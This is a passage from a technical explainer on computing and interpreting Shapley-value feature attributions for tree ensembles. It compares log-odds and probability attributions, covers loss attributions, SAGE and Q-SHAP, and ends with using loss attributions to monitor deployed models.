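A fast method for the exact values would therefore solve the dummy problem quickly, which is impossible unless P = NP. One-split trees can compute the same weighted sum, so the result also covers boosted classifiers that output probabilities. However, it is a worst-case result. With 20 players, the construction makes one vote worth about 29 units of log-odds, far more than a typical feature contributes in a real classifier. The result also does not rule out a fast method that is accurate enough in practice.

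The same paper finds that computing exact Shapley values is NP-hard for tree ensembles that classify by majority vote, again with one background row, but takes polynomial time for ensembles that sum their trees' outputs. A majority vote applies a step function to the sum of the trees' votes, so here too the difficulty comes from transforming the sum.

*What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) gives an exact algorithm that goes through every combination of one path from each tree, so it is practical only for very small ensembles. The hospital model has six combinations because its two trees have two and three leaves, but 100 trees with 64 leaves each have about 10^180.

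### Enumeration and sampling

If only a few features matter, a user can calculate the exact values by enumeration. For each background row, the user builds all the hybrid rows, runs the ensemble on them, transforms the scores and applies the Shapley formula. The user can leave out features that don't separate the background row from the explained row at any threshold. With 10 remaining features, there are 1,024 hybrids for each background row and about 100,000 for 100 rows. With 20 features, there are about 105 million for 100 rows. The user needs to calculate the hybrids' raw scores only once, even to explain both probabilities and losses.

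An additive raw output allows a faster method. A program can round each contribution to the nearest 0.01, count how many subsets have each combination of size and total score, and then apply g only once to each possible total. For 30 features with scores that span 20 units of log-odds, the table of counts has about 60,000 entries, compared with about a billion subsets. Rounding introduces a small error, and the method doesn't work if the features interact.

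For linear log-odds models with normally distributed features, *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) defines the game directly in probabilities. The average of the logistic function over such features has no closed form, so the paper replaces the logistic curve with a cumulative normal curve that stays within about 0.02 of it. This gives a simple formula for each subset's value but does not reduce the number of subsets.

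Witter, Parafita and colleagues (2026), in *Exactly Computing do-Shapley Values*, note that exact calculation takes exponential time unless the game has some structure to exploit. Their own method, for causal models, groups together subsets that must have the same value. Without such structure, the standard alternative is sampling. For a probability explanation, it can work as follows:

1. Choose a background row and an order of the features at random.
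2. Starting from the background row, switch the features to the explained row's values one at a time, and run the model after each switch.
3. Credit each feature with the change in probability when it switches.
4. Repeat with new rows and orders, and average the credits.

The average approaches the exact values as the number of repetitions grows. If a feature's credit has a standard deviation of 0.2, 400 repetitions give a standard error of 0.01. With 20 features, that takes about 8,000 runs of the model, which is practical for one prediction but slow for every row of a large dataset. The user can estimate this random sampling error from the spread of the credits. Adding background rows will not remove the rescale rule's error, because it is systematic.

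Newer estimators need fewer runs for the same accuracy. *Regression-adjusted Monte Carlo Estimators for Shapley Values and Probabilistic Values* (2025) fits a simple model to the sampled subset values, computes that model's attributions exactly and uses sampling to correct the remaining difference. The simple model can be a tree ensemble. In 90 of 112 tests with tree ensembles, fitting the model and estimating the correction on separate samples was more accurate than using the same samples for both. Using the same samples typically made the error 1.8 times as large. *Verified SHAP* computes provable bounds on the exact values, but for neural networks instead of trees.

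The rescaled values could serve as the simple model. At each switch in the sampling procedure, the user would subtract r(b) times the change in raw output from the change in probability. The average of these differences estimates the exact value minus the rescaled value, so adding it to the rescaled value gives an unbiased estimate of the exact value. If the transformation is nearly linear over the relevant range, the differences are small and a few samples may be enough.

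A search found no direct measurements of the rescale rule's error on tree ensembles. Chen and colleagues compared the rule with sampling methods on speed and on how much the output changed when they replaced highly ranked features. Neither comparison measures how far the rescaled values are from the exact ones. The error on real models is therefore uncertain, but anyone with access to a model can estimate it from the sampled differences on a few hundred rows.

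## What changes between log-odds and probability explanations

The rescale rule's error is one reason why an explanation changes between log-odds and probabilities. Exact Shapley values for the two can also differ in which feature matters most and whether a feature raised or lowered the risk.

### What one unit of log-odds is worth

Adding 1 to the log-odds always multiplies the odds by e, or about 2.72. Its effect on the probability depends on the slope of the logistic curve, p(1 − p), which is greatest when p is 0.5.

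| Starting probability | Slope, p(1 − p) | Probability after adding 1 log-odds | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.027 | +0.017 |
| 0.10 | 0.090 | 0.232 | +0.132 |
| 0.30 | 0.210 | 0.538 | +0.238 |
| 0.50 | 0.250 | 0.731 | +0.231 |
| 0.70 | 0.210 | 0.864 | +0.164 |
| 0.90 | 0.090 | 0.961 | +0.061 |
| 0.99 | 0.010 | 0.996 | +0.006 |

The step from 0.30 raises the probability slightly more than the step from 0.50 because it crosses the steepest part of the curve. At the low end, the probability rises by only 1.7 percentage points, but the risk nearly triples, from 1% to 2.7%. For rare events, log-odds therefore behave much like relative risk.

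*Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?* (Dervovic, Lécué and colleagues, 2024) shows how log-odds explanations can mislead people. In its example, a model labels anyone with a predicted risk of 0.5 or more as high-risk. Alice's risk is 0.10 and Bob's is 0.25. Both learn that raising the same feature by one unit adds 1.61 to the log-odds, which multiplies the odds by 5. Alice's risk would rise to 0.357, but Bob's would rise to 0.625, which makes him high-risk. Neither could easily have worked out the change in their risk from the number 1.61.

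They also ran a study with 36 participants, in which even skilled participants could not reliably use a small logistic regression's coefficients to work out what it would predict. The study did not test Shapley values, but a reader who wants to turn a log-odds attribution into a probability has to do the same calculation.

The proposed remedy changes the model instead of the explanation. It replaces the logistic curve with a straight line, cut off at 0 and 1, so that each unit of log-odds adds about 0.19 to the probability. Participants reasoned much more accurately about these models. On public credit datasets, the change reduced classification performance very little and calibration, the match between predicted and actual rates, somewhat more. However, the line reaches 0 and 1 at log-odds of about −2.6 and 2.6, so every risk below about 7% becomes zero. This would be a serious drawback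 for a lender or hospital that needs to tell a 1% risk from a 5% one.

### Why rankings and signs can change

With a single background row, converting a log-odds explanation to probabilities multiplies every feature's attribution by the same positive factor, so the attributions keep their order and signs. If the explained row and the background row have the same log-odds, the attributions are all set to zero instead.

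With several background rows, the factors act as weights on the comparisons. A comparison near the steep middle of the curve has a weight of up to 0.25, while one on the flat part may have a weight near zero. A feature drops in the ranking if its largest log-odds contributions come from comparisons with low weights. Its sign can change only if it raises the log-odds in some comparisons and lowers them in others, as feature B did in the earlier example with two background rows.

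The SHAP documentation page *How a squashing function can effect feature importance* gives an extreme example of a change in feature ranking. The model adds 1 to the log-odds if feature A is above 0, and 100 if feature B is above 1.5. The explained row has zero for both features, and the background data has 500 rows. The last row of the table shows the results of applying the rescale rule to the same data.

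| | A | B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Log-odds | −0.51 | −6.00 |
| Probability, exact | −0.113 | −0.027 |
| Probability, rescale rule | −0.110 | −0.030 |

B is above 1.5 in only 30 of the background rows, but each of those rows contributes −100 to B's log-odds total. In probability, each contributes at most 0.5 in magnitude, because the explained row's probability is 0.5 and no probability exceeds 1. A contributes −0.231 in each of 238 rows, which is enough to rank A first in probability.

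Rankings for a whole dataset can also change because each explained row has its own rescale factors. Analysts usually rank features by the average size of their attributions over many explained rows, so the order can change even if all the rows share a single background row.

Chen and colleagues plotted TreeSHAP's log-odds attributions beside the rescaled probability attributions for a model that predicts mortality from US health survey data. The two plots ranked the important features differently. They say this is expected because probability is a nonlinear function of log-odds. Some of the difference could also come from the rescale rule's approximation, and the plots don't show how much is due to that and how much to the change from log-odds to probability.

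*Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* avoids this problem because it does not use the rescale rule. The paper simulates a logistic model with two independent, normally distributed features and calculates Shapley values in both units for a million cases. The table shows how often the two units disagreed when the average log-odds were zero.

| Standard deviations of the two log-odds contributions | Different sign | Different top feature |
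| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.02 and 0.01 | 0.00% | 0.00% |
| 2 and 1 | 6.45% | 3.53% |
| 200 and 100 | 21.34% | 6.95% |

In the first row, all the cases lie on a short, nearly straight stretch of the logistic curve, so explanations in the two units agree. The middle row is most like an ordinary classifier. Its disagreement rates rose to 10.71% and 5.53% when the average log-odds were 1 instead of 0.

One cause of the sign changes is that a row with the average log-odds need not have the average probability. Suppose the average log-odds are 1 and the explained row has the average value of both features, so each feature's log-odds attribution is zero. The row's probability is 0.73, but with standard deviations of 2 and 1, the average probability is only about 0.64. This is because the curve flattens towards the top, so a drop in log-odds from 1 lowers the probability more than an equal rise increases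 it. The two features' probability attributions must therefore sum to about 0.09, although neither feature raised the log-odds.

### Averaging before or after the conversion

Explanations that use a background population average over it, and the result depends on whether log-odds are converted to probabilities before or after averaging. *Conditional Weight of Evidence for Gradient-Boosted Credit Models* (Sudjianto and Burakov, 2026) gives an example with two equally likely cases, whose log-odds of 0 and 4 correspond to probabilities of 0.500 and 0.982. The last column gives the total that the features must explain for an applicant whose log-odds are also 4.

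| Calculation | Average | Total to explain |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average the log-odds | 2 | 2 |
| Average the probabilities | 0.741 | 0.241 |
| Average the probabilities, then convert to log-odds | 1.05 | 2.95 |

TreeSHAP's raw explanation uses the first calculation, and a probability explanation uses the second. The third converts back to log-odds but gives a different answer from the first, because log-odds of 2 correspond to a probability of 0.881, which is above the average probability of 0.741.

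The order of averaging and converting to log-odds matters for every subset of known features as well as for the reference value, so the third calculation defines a separate game. Interventional TreeSHAP can't compute that game's Shapley values by averaging over background rows, because the log-odds of an average probability generally differ from the average of the log-odds. Rescaling doesn't help, for the same reason. With only one background row, the first and third calculations agree because there is nothing to average.

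The third calculation is useful for measuring evidence. Suppose a lender knows only part of an applicant's record. The average default probability among people who share that part is the applicant's risk given what the lender knows, and its log-odds measure how strongly the known information indicates default. Sudjianto and Burakov prove that Shapley values measure evidence in this sense if the model's probabilities are correct, absent features follow their distribution among similar applicants, and the averaging uses probabilities.

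### Evidence and the reasons for refusing credit

Their main measure, conditional weight of evidence, is the log-odds of default given an applicant's full credit record, minus the log-odds given everything in the record except one characteristic. For example, applicants with the same remaining record might default 10% of the time, and information about this applicant's revolving credit, such as credit card balances, might raise the estimate to 20%. The odds rise by a factor of 2.25, so the evidence is ln 2.25, or about 0.81.

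Sudjianto and Burakov conclude that this conditional evidence is not an adverse-action reason, the term in US lending law for a reason for refusing credit. Under US Regulation B, lenders that refuse credit must give applicants specific reasons or tell them of their right to obtain them. The reasons must relate to the factors the lender actually considered or scored, so they have to explain the applicant's score. Conditional evidence instead measures how much a characteristic adds to what the rest of the record already shows about default.

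If two fields record the same missed payment, removing either one loses no information, so each field has zero conditional evidence. The missed payment may still be the main cause of the low credit score.

Sudjianto and Burakov find the reasons for a refusal by comparing the applicant with people who narrowly passed and using Shapley values to divide the difference in log-odds. They tested this on simulated credit records, with 400 refused applicants in each of five runs. Missed payments were the leading reason for 57% of these applicants and revolving credit for 26%. On average, revolving credit accounted for 0.42 of the gap in log-odds, but its conditional evidence was only 0.19, probably because the rest of the record already contained much of the same information.

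Changing the comparison group changed the leading reason for 32% of refused applicants. The first group was a random sample of people who narrowly passed, and the second consisted of those whose records were most similar to the applicant's according to the model.

In the most pronounced case, an applicant had a recent serious delinquency and was using 53% of the available revolving credit. When the applicant was compared with the random group, missed payments contributed 1.87 and revolving credit −0.07. Everyone in the similar group had also missed payments, and they used only 27% of their revolving credit on average. When the applicant was compared with them, missed payments contributed 0.61 and revolving credit 1.14. Both explanations add up correctly, so a lender can't use the arithmetic to decide which group to use.

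The choice between log-odds and probability probably matters much less here, because the people who narrowly passed all score within 0.3 log-odds of the cutoff and so have similar rescale factors. With a cutoff of −2 and an applicant at −0.5, for example, the factors range only from 0.159 to 0.172. The rescale rule would rank the reasons almost identically in either unit, although exact probability values might still differ. The official interpretations of Regulation B also describe comparisons with all applicants, whose factors would vary much more.

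### The case for each unit

A boosted classifier fits each new tree on the log-odds scale, so TreeSHAP's attributions on that scale show how the model reached its score. Shapley values follow the model's calculation even more closely in naive Bayes, a classifier that adds a separate log-odds term for each feature. Lemaire and Clérot (2026) show in *From Log-Odds to Shapley Values* that, with two classes, a feature's Shapley value is its own term minus that term's average over the reference population.

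Lenders often recalibrate a model's probabilities by multiplying its log-odds by a positive constant and adding another constant. As Sudjianto and Burakov note, this multiplies every log-odds attribution by the first constant, so the attributions keep the same ranking if the comparison group doesn't change. The ranking of probability attributions can change, because recalibration moves cases to different parts of the logistic curve.

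SHAP's documentation describes log-odds as a measure of evidence. Raising a probability from 98% to 99.99% takes about 5.3 units of log-odds, while raising it from 50% to 60% takes about 0.4. In probability, the first change is 0.02 and the second is 0.10. Log-odds are the better choice when near-certainty matters, for example if a system acts automatically only when the predicted probability reaches 99.9%. For most decisions, the move from 50% to 60% matters more.

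The main argument for probabilities is that more people understand them. Chen and colleagues recommend them for communicating with non-technical collaborators, but accept that log-odds are also natural because the model produces them. Average probability attributions, unlike average log-odds attributions, also convert directly into expected numbers of events. In a model of mortality, a feature whose attribution averages 0.05 over 1,000 patients accounts for 50 predicted deaths.

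*Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* concludes that a model has no single Shapley explanation, because the attributions depend on which of its outputs the user explains. This is consistent with Shapley's theorem, which guarantees a unique division for each game, because explaining a different output changes the game. The paper recommends choosing the output that matches the model's use: the probability for estimating default rates, and the decision itself, coded as 0 or 1, for accepting or refusing loans.

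Attributions for the decision jump at the cutoff, so two almost identical applicants can receive very different explanations. In the simulation with standard deviations of 2 and 1, the decision attributions had a different sign from the log-odds attributions in 21.63% of cases. Sudjianto and Burakov's method of explaining the gap in scores avoids the jump while still comparing refused applicants with successful ones.

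Comparisons between models need a common unit. *Benchmarking Classical Machine Learning Models for Shading-Fault Detection in Rooftop Photovoltaic Systems* (2026) explains several classifiers that detect shade on solar panels. The software returned log-odds for logistic regression and XGBoost but probabilities for the others, so the study converted each model's attributions to shares of their total. This puts the numbers on the same scale but does not remove the effect of the unit. In another of the two-feature simulations, the stronger feature was 5.00 times as important as the weaker one in log-odds and 6.41 times as important in probability. Its share in the same model would therefore be 83% in log-odds and 87% in probability. Explaining every model's probability would be fairer.

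### More than two classes

A classifier with three or more classes usually has a raw score for each class. Softmax turns the scores into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials, so every probability depends on all the scores. Sarpong and Commey define the explained output in such models as the raw score of one class, which can rise while the probability of that class falls.

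With more than two classes, a feature can raise a class's score but lower its probability. Suppose classes A, B and C all have scores of zero, so each has a probability of 0.333. A feature then adds 1 to A's score and 3 to B's. A's probability falls to 0.114 because B's rises to 0.844. *ECSEL* (2026), a paper on classifiers built from learned equations, shows that for small changes, a feature raises a class's probability only if its effect on that class's score exceeds its average effect on all the classes' scores, weighted by their probabilities. Here the average is 4/3, which is more than A's 1.

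Raw scores are also ambiguous, because adding the same amount to every class's score leaves the probabilities unchanged. In *Axiomatic Interpretability for Multiclass Additive Models*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2018) plot six toy models that make identical predictions, even though some of their score curves rise and others fall. They adjust an additive model's curves to rise and fall with the class probabilities, without changing any prediction.

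Applying the rescale rule to a class's score alone can fail to explain a change in that class's probability. If a feature changes only class B's score, class A's probability changes but A's score doesn't. The denominator of A's rescale factor is then zero, and the convention of setting the factor to zero would leave the whole change in A's probability unattributed.

A simple alternative is to explain why the model favours one class over another. The logarithm of the ratio of A's probability to B's equals A's score minus B's score, so its exact attributions are A's TreeSHAP values minus B's. In the example, the feature contributes 1 − 3 = −2 to A relative to B. Any amount added to both scores cancels out.

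*Explaining a Probabilistic Prediction on the Simplex with Shapley Compositions* (Noé, Perelló-Nieto and colleagues, 2024) extends this idea to all the classes at once. It represents each feature's contribution as a vector that shifts the whole set of probabilities, and proves that only one way of dividing the prediction among the features has the usual properties of linearity, symmetry and efficiency. For a softmax model, the calculation amounts to taking each feature's raw attributions and subtracting their average over the classes. In the example, 1, 3 and 0 become −0.33, 1.67 and −1.33, so A's value becomes negative.

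These values are still not probability attributions, because they compare each class with the plain average, while the condition in *ECSEL* uses an average weighted by probability. If C had started with a probability close to 1, the same feature would have made A more likely, despite the value of −0.33.

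## Attributing the loss on a single case

Log-odds and probability attributions explain a model's prediction. Once the user knows the actual outcome, the same TreeSHAP run can also explain how wrong the prediction was by dividing the loss among the features.

### The reference loss depends on the label

The label y is the known outcome. For a classifier, it is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. For a regression model, it is the true value. With the label fixed, the loss depends only on the raw output, so it can serve as the transformation g. For log-odds z, the log loss for either label is:

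g(z) = ln(1 + e^z) − y × z

A feature's loss attribution is its share of the difference between the loss on the explained row and the reference loss, which is an average over the background rows. The calculation ignores the background rows' own outcomes and uses the explained row's label in every comparison. The reference loss is therefore the average loss the explained row would have if the model gave it each background row's prediction in turn, not the model's usual error on the background data.

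Suppose a model gives every background patient a 1% risk of dying. The reference loss is −ln(0.01) = 4.61 for a patient who dies and −ln(0.99) = 0.01 for one who survives. A survivor's loss can hardly fall below the reference, so nearly all the possible improvement comes from the few patients who die.

### How to read the signs

A negative loss attribution means the feature's value reduced the error relative to the background, and a positive one means it increased the error. In the hospital example, age and blood pressure both raised the predicted risk. Their loss attributions are negative if the patient dies and positive if the patient survives.

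A positive value on one case is weak evidence of a fault. If a model correctly gives 100 patients a 10% risk of death, about ten will die. For those ten, any feature that lowered the risk relative to the background tends to receive a positive loss attribution, although the model made no mistake. A pattern across many cases is more informative.

Some methods reverse the sign so that larger numbers mean a more useful feature. The qshap software does this when it reports contributions to R-squared, so users should check the sign convention before comparing packages.

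### The rescale factors for two common losses

The slope of the log loss at z is p(z) − y, where p(z) is the predicted probability at that score. The rescale factor averages this slope, so it is the average predicted probability between the two log-odds scores, minus the label:

r(b) = [ ln(1 + e^f(x)) − ln(1 + e^f(b)) ] / [ f(x) − f(b) ] − y

The fraction is the average probability, with every log-odds score between f(b) and f(x) counted equally. It always lies between 0 and 1, so the factor lies between −1 and 0 if the event happened and between 0 and 1 if it didn't. In a single comparison, a feature's loss attribution is therefore never larger in size than its log-odds attribution. A feature that raised the log-odds gets a negative loss attribution if the event happened and a positive one if it didn't.

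For squared loss, the factor found earlier is:

r(b) = f(x) + f(b) − 2y

For squared loss, the rescale factor is twice the amount by which the midpoint of the two predictions exceeds the true value. Suppose a house sold for 240 (in thousands of dollars), and the model predicted 300 for it and 200 for the background house. The factor is 300 + 200 − 480 = 20. If floor area raised the prediction by 150 and location lowered it by 50, multiplying by 20 gives loss attributions of 3,000 and −1,000. Their sum of 2,000 equals the change in squared loss, from 1,600 at a prediction of 200 to 3,600 at 300. If the house had sold for 260, the factor would be −20 and both attributions would change sign.

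The squared-loss factor has no upper limit, so a few houses with very large errors can dominate an average of loss attributions. Checking the individual cases when the average changes shows whether the change comes from many of them or only a few.

Similarly, for models of counts, *Conditional expectation network for SHAP* (2023) divides the Poisson deviance, a standard loss, among the features of each observation. If the raw output is the logarithm of the predicted count, the rescale factor for this loss is twice the average predicted count between the two scores, minus twice the actual count. The paper computes Shapley values in another way, and uses only a random subsample of the test data because the calculation is demanding.

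### The two-row example with each label

In the example with features A and B, the explained row has log-odds of 2, and the background rows b1 and b2 have log-odds of −2 and 6. The average predicted probability is 0.500 between −2 and 2, and 0.969 between 2 and 6. Subtracting the label from each average gives that background row's factor, and each factor multiplies the row's earlier log-odds attributions (3 and 1 for b1, −1 and −3 for b2).

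| | Factor, label 1 | A | B | Factor, label 0 | A | B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compared with b1 | −0.500 | −1.500 | −0.500 | 0.500 | +1.500 | +0.500 |
| Compared with b2 | −0.031 | +0.031 | +0.093 | 0.969 | −0.969 | −2.907 |
| Average | | −0.734 | −0.203 | | +0.266 | −1.203 |

The sums should match the explained row's loss minus the reference loss:

| | Loss on x | Loss with b1's score | Loss with b2's score | Reference loss | Difference |
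| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Label 1 | 0.127 | 2.127 | 0.002 | 1.065 | −0.938 |
| Label 0 | 2.127 | 0.127 | 6.002 | 3.065 | −0.938 |

Both pairs of averages add up to −0.938, apart from rounding. The two differences are equal only because the explained row's log-odds happen to equal the background's average.

With label 0, the model was badly wrong, since it gave a probability of 0.881 to something that didn't happen. The total is still negative because b2's probability of 0.998 would have given a much higher loss, which raises the background's average. A negative total means that the prediction's loss was below that average, though the prediction may still have been poor.

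Changing the label from 0 to 1 lowers A's loss attribution by 1 and raises B's by 1. The label y enters the log loss only through the term −y × z, which is linear in the log-odds z, so the change subtracts each feature's average log-odds attribution, which is +1 for A and −1 for B.

Changing the label shifts the exact Shapley values and the rescale rule's values by the same amount, so the rule's error doesn't depend on the label unless a background row ties with the explained row. In this example, the exact values are −0.729 and −0.208 for label 1, and 0.271 and −1.208 for label 0, and the rule is off by about 0.005 each time. The error is larger in the hospital example, where the rule gives age −1.247 if the patient dies and 1.753 if the patient survives. The exact values are −1.349 and 1.651, so the rule is 0.102 too high in both cases.

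### What a matching total can show

*Explaining the Loss of a Tree Model*, a notebook in the SHAP documentation, trains an XGBoost classifier and explains its log loss on ten rows. It adds each row's attributions to the reference loss for that row's label and prints the results beside the losses computed directly from the predicted probabilities. The ten losses range from 0.0005 to 1.76, and the largest difference between the two calculations is less than one millionth.

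This check confirms efficiency and would catch some mistakes, such as using one reference loss for both labels. In the two-row example, that mistake would make one label's total wrong by 2. As with probabilities, the individual values can still be wrong when the total is correct. The hospital values for age pass this check despite their error of 0.102.

### Two ways to average over the background

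With several background rows, there are two reasonable ways to define the loss when only some features are known. A program can compute the loss for each hybrid row and average the losses:

v(S) = (1/R) Σ_b loss( prediction for the hybrid row of b, y )

Or it can average the predictions and compute one loss:

v(S) = loss( (1/R) Σ_b prediction for the hybrid row of b, y )

Averaging the loss over the hybrid rows and taking the loss of their average prediction define different games with different Shapley values. The rescale rule approximates the average-loss game, because it converts each comparison separately before averaging. For squared loss, the two games differ by the variance of the hybrid rows' predictions, because the average of (prediction − y)² equals the squared error of the average prediction plus that variance.

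We can see how much this matters by treating the scores in the two-row example as a regression model's predictions, with a true value of 3.

| Features taken from x | Predictions | Average loss | Loss of average prediction | Variance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neither | −2 and 6 | 17 | 1 | 16 |
| A | 1 and 5 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| B | −1 and 3 | 8 | 4 | 4 |
| Both | 2 and 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Shapley value for A | | −10 | −2 | −8 |
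| Shapley value for B | | −6 | 2 | −8 |

B reduces the error in the average-loss game because learning its value rules out some very wrong predictions. It increases the error in the other game, where the average prediction of 2 is already close to the truth and learning B alone moves it away, to 1. The totals are −16 in the average-loss game and 0 in the other.

The average-loss game usually makes features look more helpful, because each known feature tends to reduce the variance of the predictions. That variance doesn't depend on the label, so if only a row's outcome changes, its attributions change by the same amount in both games.

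For log loss, the average loss is still never lower than the loss of the average prediction, whether the program averages log-odds or probabilities. However, the gap between the two is no longer a variance, and averaging log-odds gives a different game from averaging probabilities.

Published definitions use different games. *Explaining by Removing* (Covert, Lundberg and Lee, 2020), which classifies 26 explanation methods, gives the name LossSHAP to Shapley explanations of the loss on a single case. It defines LossSHAP by averaging predictions before computing the loss. Interventional TreeSHAP with the rescale rule does not follow that definition.

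In *Explainable Adaptive Tree-based Model Selection for Time-Series Forecasting*, Jakobs and Saadallah (2024) write out the average-loss game for squared loss instead and use it to choose between forecasting models. For each stretch of past data, they find the most accurate model and attribute its loss to each past value it used as input. They reverse the signs, keep only the sequences of values that reduced the loss most, and store them as examples of where that model works well. To make a new forecast, they pick the model whose stored examples most resemble the latest data. On 1,032 time series, they report results as good as or better than those of existing methods.

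### SAGE and the importance of a feature across a dataset

Averaging a feature's loss attributions over many cases measures how much the feature contributes to the model's accuracy. The average size of its prediction attributions does not measure this, because a feature can change predictions a great deal without improving them. For example, if a model has learned a chance pattern in its training data, the feature involved may have large log-odds attributions on new data while its loss attributions average zero or above.

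SAGE, short for Shapley additive global importance, defines importance directly through the loss. Covert, Lundberg and Lee (2020), in *Understanding Global Feature Contributions With Additive Importance Measures*, start with a model that knows no features and always gives its average prediction. The value of a subset of features is the reduction in expected loss when the model can use them:

v(S) = expected loss of the average prediction − expected loss when the features in S are known

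SAGE values are the Shapley values of this game, so they add up to the total reduction in loss. By linearity, each SAGE value equals the average of the feature's loss attributions over all cases, with the sign reversed. *A Theoretical Framework for Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values* (2025) states the same link. The link holds for the loss of an averaged prediction. Averages from the rescale rule approximate the other game, so they would differ from SAGE values even if the rule were exact.

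If the model is as good as possible for the data, SAGE values also describe the data. With log loss, the value of a subset of features is then its mutual information with the outcome, which is how much knowing those features reduces uncertainty about the outcome. No feature can then have a negative SAGE value. These results assume that absent features follow their distribution given the known ones. The practical algorithm draws them independently of the known features, as interventional TreeSHAP does, so its values reflect more of how the model works and less of the information in the data.

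The algorithm estimates the dataset's average directly by sampling cases and feature orders at random. In Covert and colleagues' tests, explaining every case accurately and then averaging took 100 to 10,000 times as many model runs. That ratio is roughly the number of cases in the dataset, because errors on individual cases cancel in the average and don't have to be removed case by case. The tests used sampling for the individual explanations, so the comparison doesn't apply to TreeSHAP.

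To test the values, the researchers retrained models on several thousand subsets of features for each of five datasets, then measured how well a subset's total importance predicted the retrained model's performance. SAGE had the highest correlation on three datasets, but its lead over permutation importance was tiny. On bank marketing data, for example, the correlations were 0.994 and 0.992. Both methods did poorly on images of handwritten digits, with correlations of about 0.49. The experiment gives little reason to prefer SAGE for ranking whole subsets, although SAGE did better at picking out the most important pixels.

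### Exact contributions to R-squared

For squared loss, tree models allow an exact calculation without sampling. R-squared is the proportion of the squared error around the average outcome that the model removes:

R² = 1 − (sum of the model's squared errors) / (sum of squared differences from the average outcome)

Jiang, Zhang and Zhang (2024), in *Fast Calculation of Feature Contributions in Boosting Trees*, introduced an algorithm called Q-SHAP that divides R-squared among the features. It relies on expanding the squared loss:

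(y − prediction)² = y² − 2y × prediction + prediction²

The y² term of the squared loss is the same for every subset of features, so it contributes nothing to any feature's attribution. If T1 is a feature's ordinary path-dependent Shapley value, and T2 is its Shapley value when the game is the squared prediction, then the feature's loss attribution for one tree is T2 − 2y × T1.

In Tree A from the fever and cough example, the average prediction is 20 with neither symptom known, 40 with one and 80 with both, so T1 is 30 for each symptom. The squares of these predictions are 400, 1,600 and 6,400. Each symptom adds 1,200 to the square if it comes first and 4,800 if it comes second, so T2 is 3,000. If the patient's true score is 70, each symptom's loss attribution is 3,000 − 2 × 70 × 30 = −1,200. The two attributions sum to −2,400, which matches the change in squared loss from 2,500 to 100. This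 calculation squares an average prediction, so Q-SHAP uses the same kind of game as SAGE.

Computing T2 takes the most time because it involves every pair of leaves. For a tree with L leaves and depth D, the time per row is O(L²D²), compared with O(LD²) for the original TreeSHAP. A full tree of depth 6 has 64 leaves, so the extra factor of L is 64.

For a boosted ensemble, Q-SHAP replaces y with the error left by the earlier trees and scales each tree's output by the learning rate. It then adds up each feature's loss attributions over all trees and rows, reverses the sign, and divides by the denominator of R-squared to get that feature's contribution.

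Jiang and colleagues compared Q-SHAP with SAGE and SPVIM, another sampling method that measures importance by predictive performance. SAGE and SPVIM could not handle all the genes or stocks in the two larger datasets, so the team used Q-SHAP to choose 100 features from each dataset and refitted the models.

| Predicted outcome | Features | Q-SHAP | SAGE | SPVIM |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Health insurance costs | 8 | 32 seconds | 6 minutes | 22 minutes |
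| Prostate cancer grade | 100 genes | 128 seconds | 43 minutes | 67 hours |
| Nvidia's daily stock return | 100 stocks | 41 seconds | 26 hours | 138 hours |

They also simulated data for which they could calculate the true contributions. In one setting, with 1,000 rows, 100 features and a true R-squared of about 0.89, Q-SHAP's total was 0.02 to 0.03 too high on average. SAGE's was 0.05 to 0.06 too low, and SPVIM's was about 0.25 too high. Q-SHAP's small excess may come from overfitting, since it exactly divides the fitted model's R-squared among the features. Q-SHAP works only with trees and squared loss, while SAGE works with any model and many losses.

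The 2026 qshap package provides the algorithm in R and Python, and adds a faster version for oblivious trees, which are common in CatBoost and apply the same test at every node of a given depth. Two rows that reach the same leaf of such a tree pass and fail the same tests, so they have the same T1 and T2, and the program needs to calculate these values only once per leaf. With 100 trees of depth 6, the running time rose only from 0.09 to 0.14 seconds as the number of rows grew from 1,000 to 100,000. In tests with up to 10,000 rows, this version was 26.5 to 590.9 times as fast as the general one and gave practically identical results.

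Jiang and colleagues fitted a small XGBoost model to house prices in 20,640 Californian census areas. The model's R-squared was 0.765, of which median income contributed 0.466 and closeness to the ocean 0.115. They calculated these shares on the data they had used to fit the model, so the shares describe how much each feature helped the model fit those areas. If a model is overfitted, a feature that is useless on new data could still get a large share.

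### A test of feature selection

*Explainable AI for Trees* reports a simulation that tested whether average loss attributions can find the features that matter. The researchers generated 1,000 datasets with 200 independent features, only some of which affected the outcome. The outcome depended in part on strong three-way interactions, which were products in one version of the experiment and minimums in another. The researchers fitted both single trees and ensembles of ten trees.

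They ranked the features in four ways: by average loss attribution, average size of the prediction attributions, gain, and permutation importance. If the true model used 20 features, for example, a ranking's score was the proportion of those features that appeared in its top 20.

Both rankings based on Shapley values recovered more of the true features than gain or permutation importance in every version, with p-values below 10⁻⁷. The paper suggests that gain did worse because it is inconsistent, and permutation importance because it misses complex interactions. Permuting a feature leaves the others intact, so it measures only what the feature contributes when added last, while Shapley values also count what it contributes when added earlier.

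The small p-values show that the advantage was consistent across the simulated datasets, but with 1,000 datasets even a slight advantage can produce such p-values. The strong interactions also favoured methods that account for them, and ten trees are far fewer than most boosted models use. Ranking by prediction attributions beat gain and permutation importance too, so the experiment is clearer evidence for using Shapley values in feature selection than for explaining the loss. The features were independent, so the experiment doesn't test how well the rankings work when several features carry the same information.

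## Using loss attributions to monitor a deployed model

If a feature reduced a model's error last year and increases it this year, either the feature's data or its relationship with the outcome has probably changed. *Explainable AI for Trees* proposes plotting each feature's average loss attribution over time to catch such changes in deployed models.

### The monitoring procedure

The procedure has four steps:

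1. Store the inputs and the prediction for every case, and add the true outcome when it arrives.
2. Compute each case's loss attributions, using the same background rows every time.
3. For each feature, average the attributions over successive periods or over a moving window of cases, and plot the averages.
4. When a feature's average rises, check how the organisation collects its data and whether its relationship with the outcome has changed.

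The averages need a baseline from cases that the model did not train on. Models usually fit their training cases better than new ones, so loss attributions tend to rise above their training level as soon as deployment begins, even if nothing is wrong.

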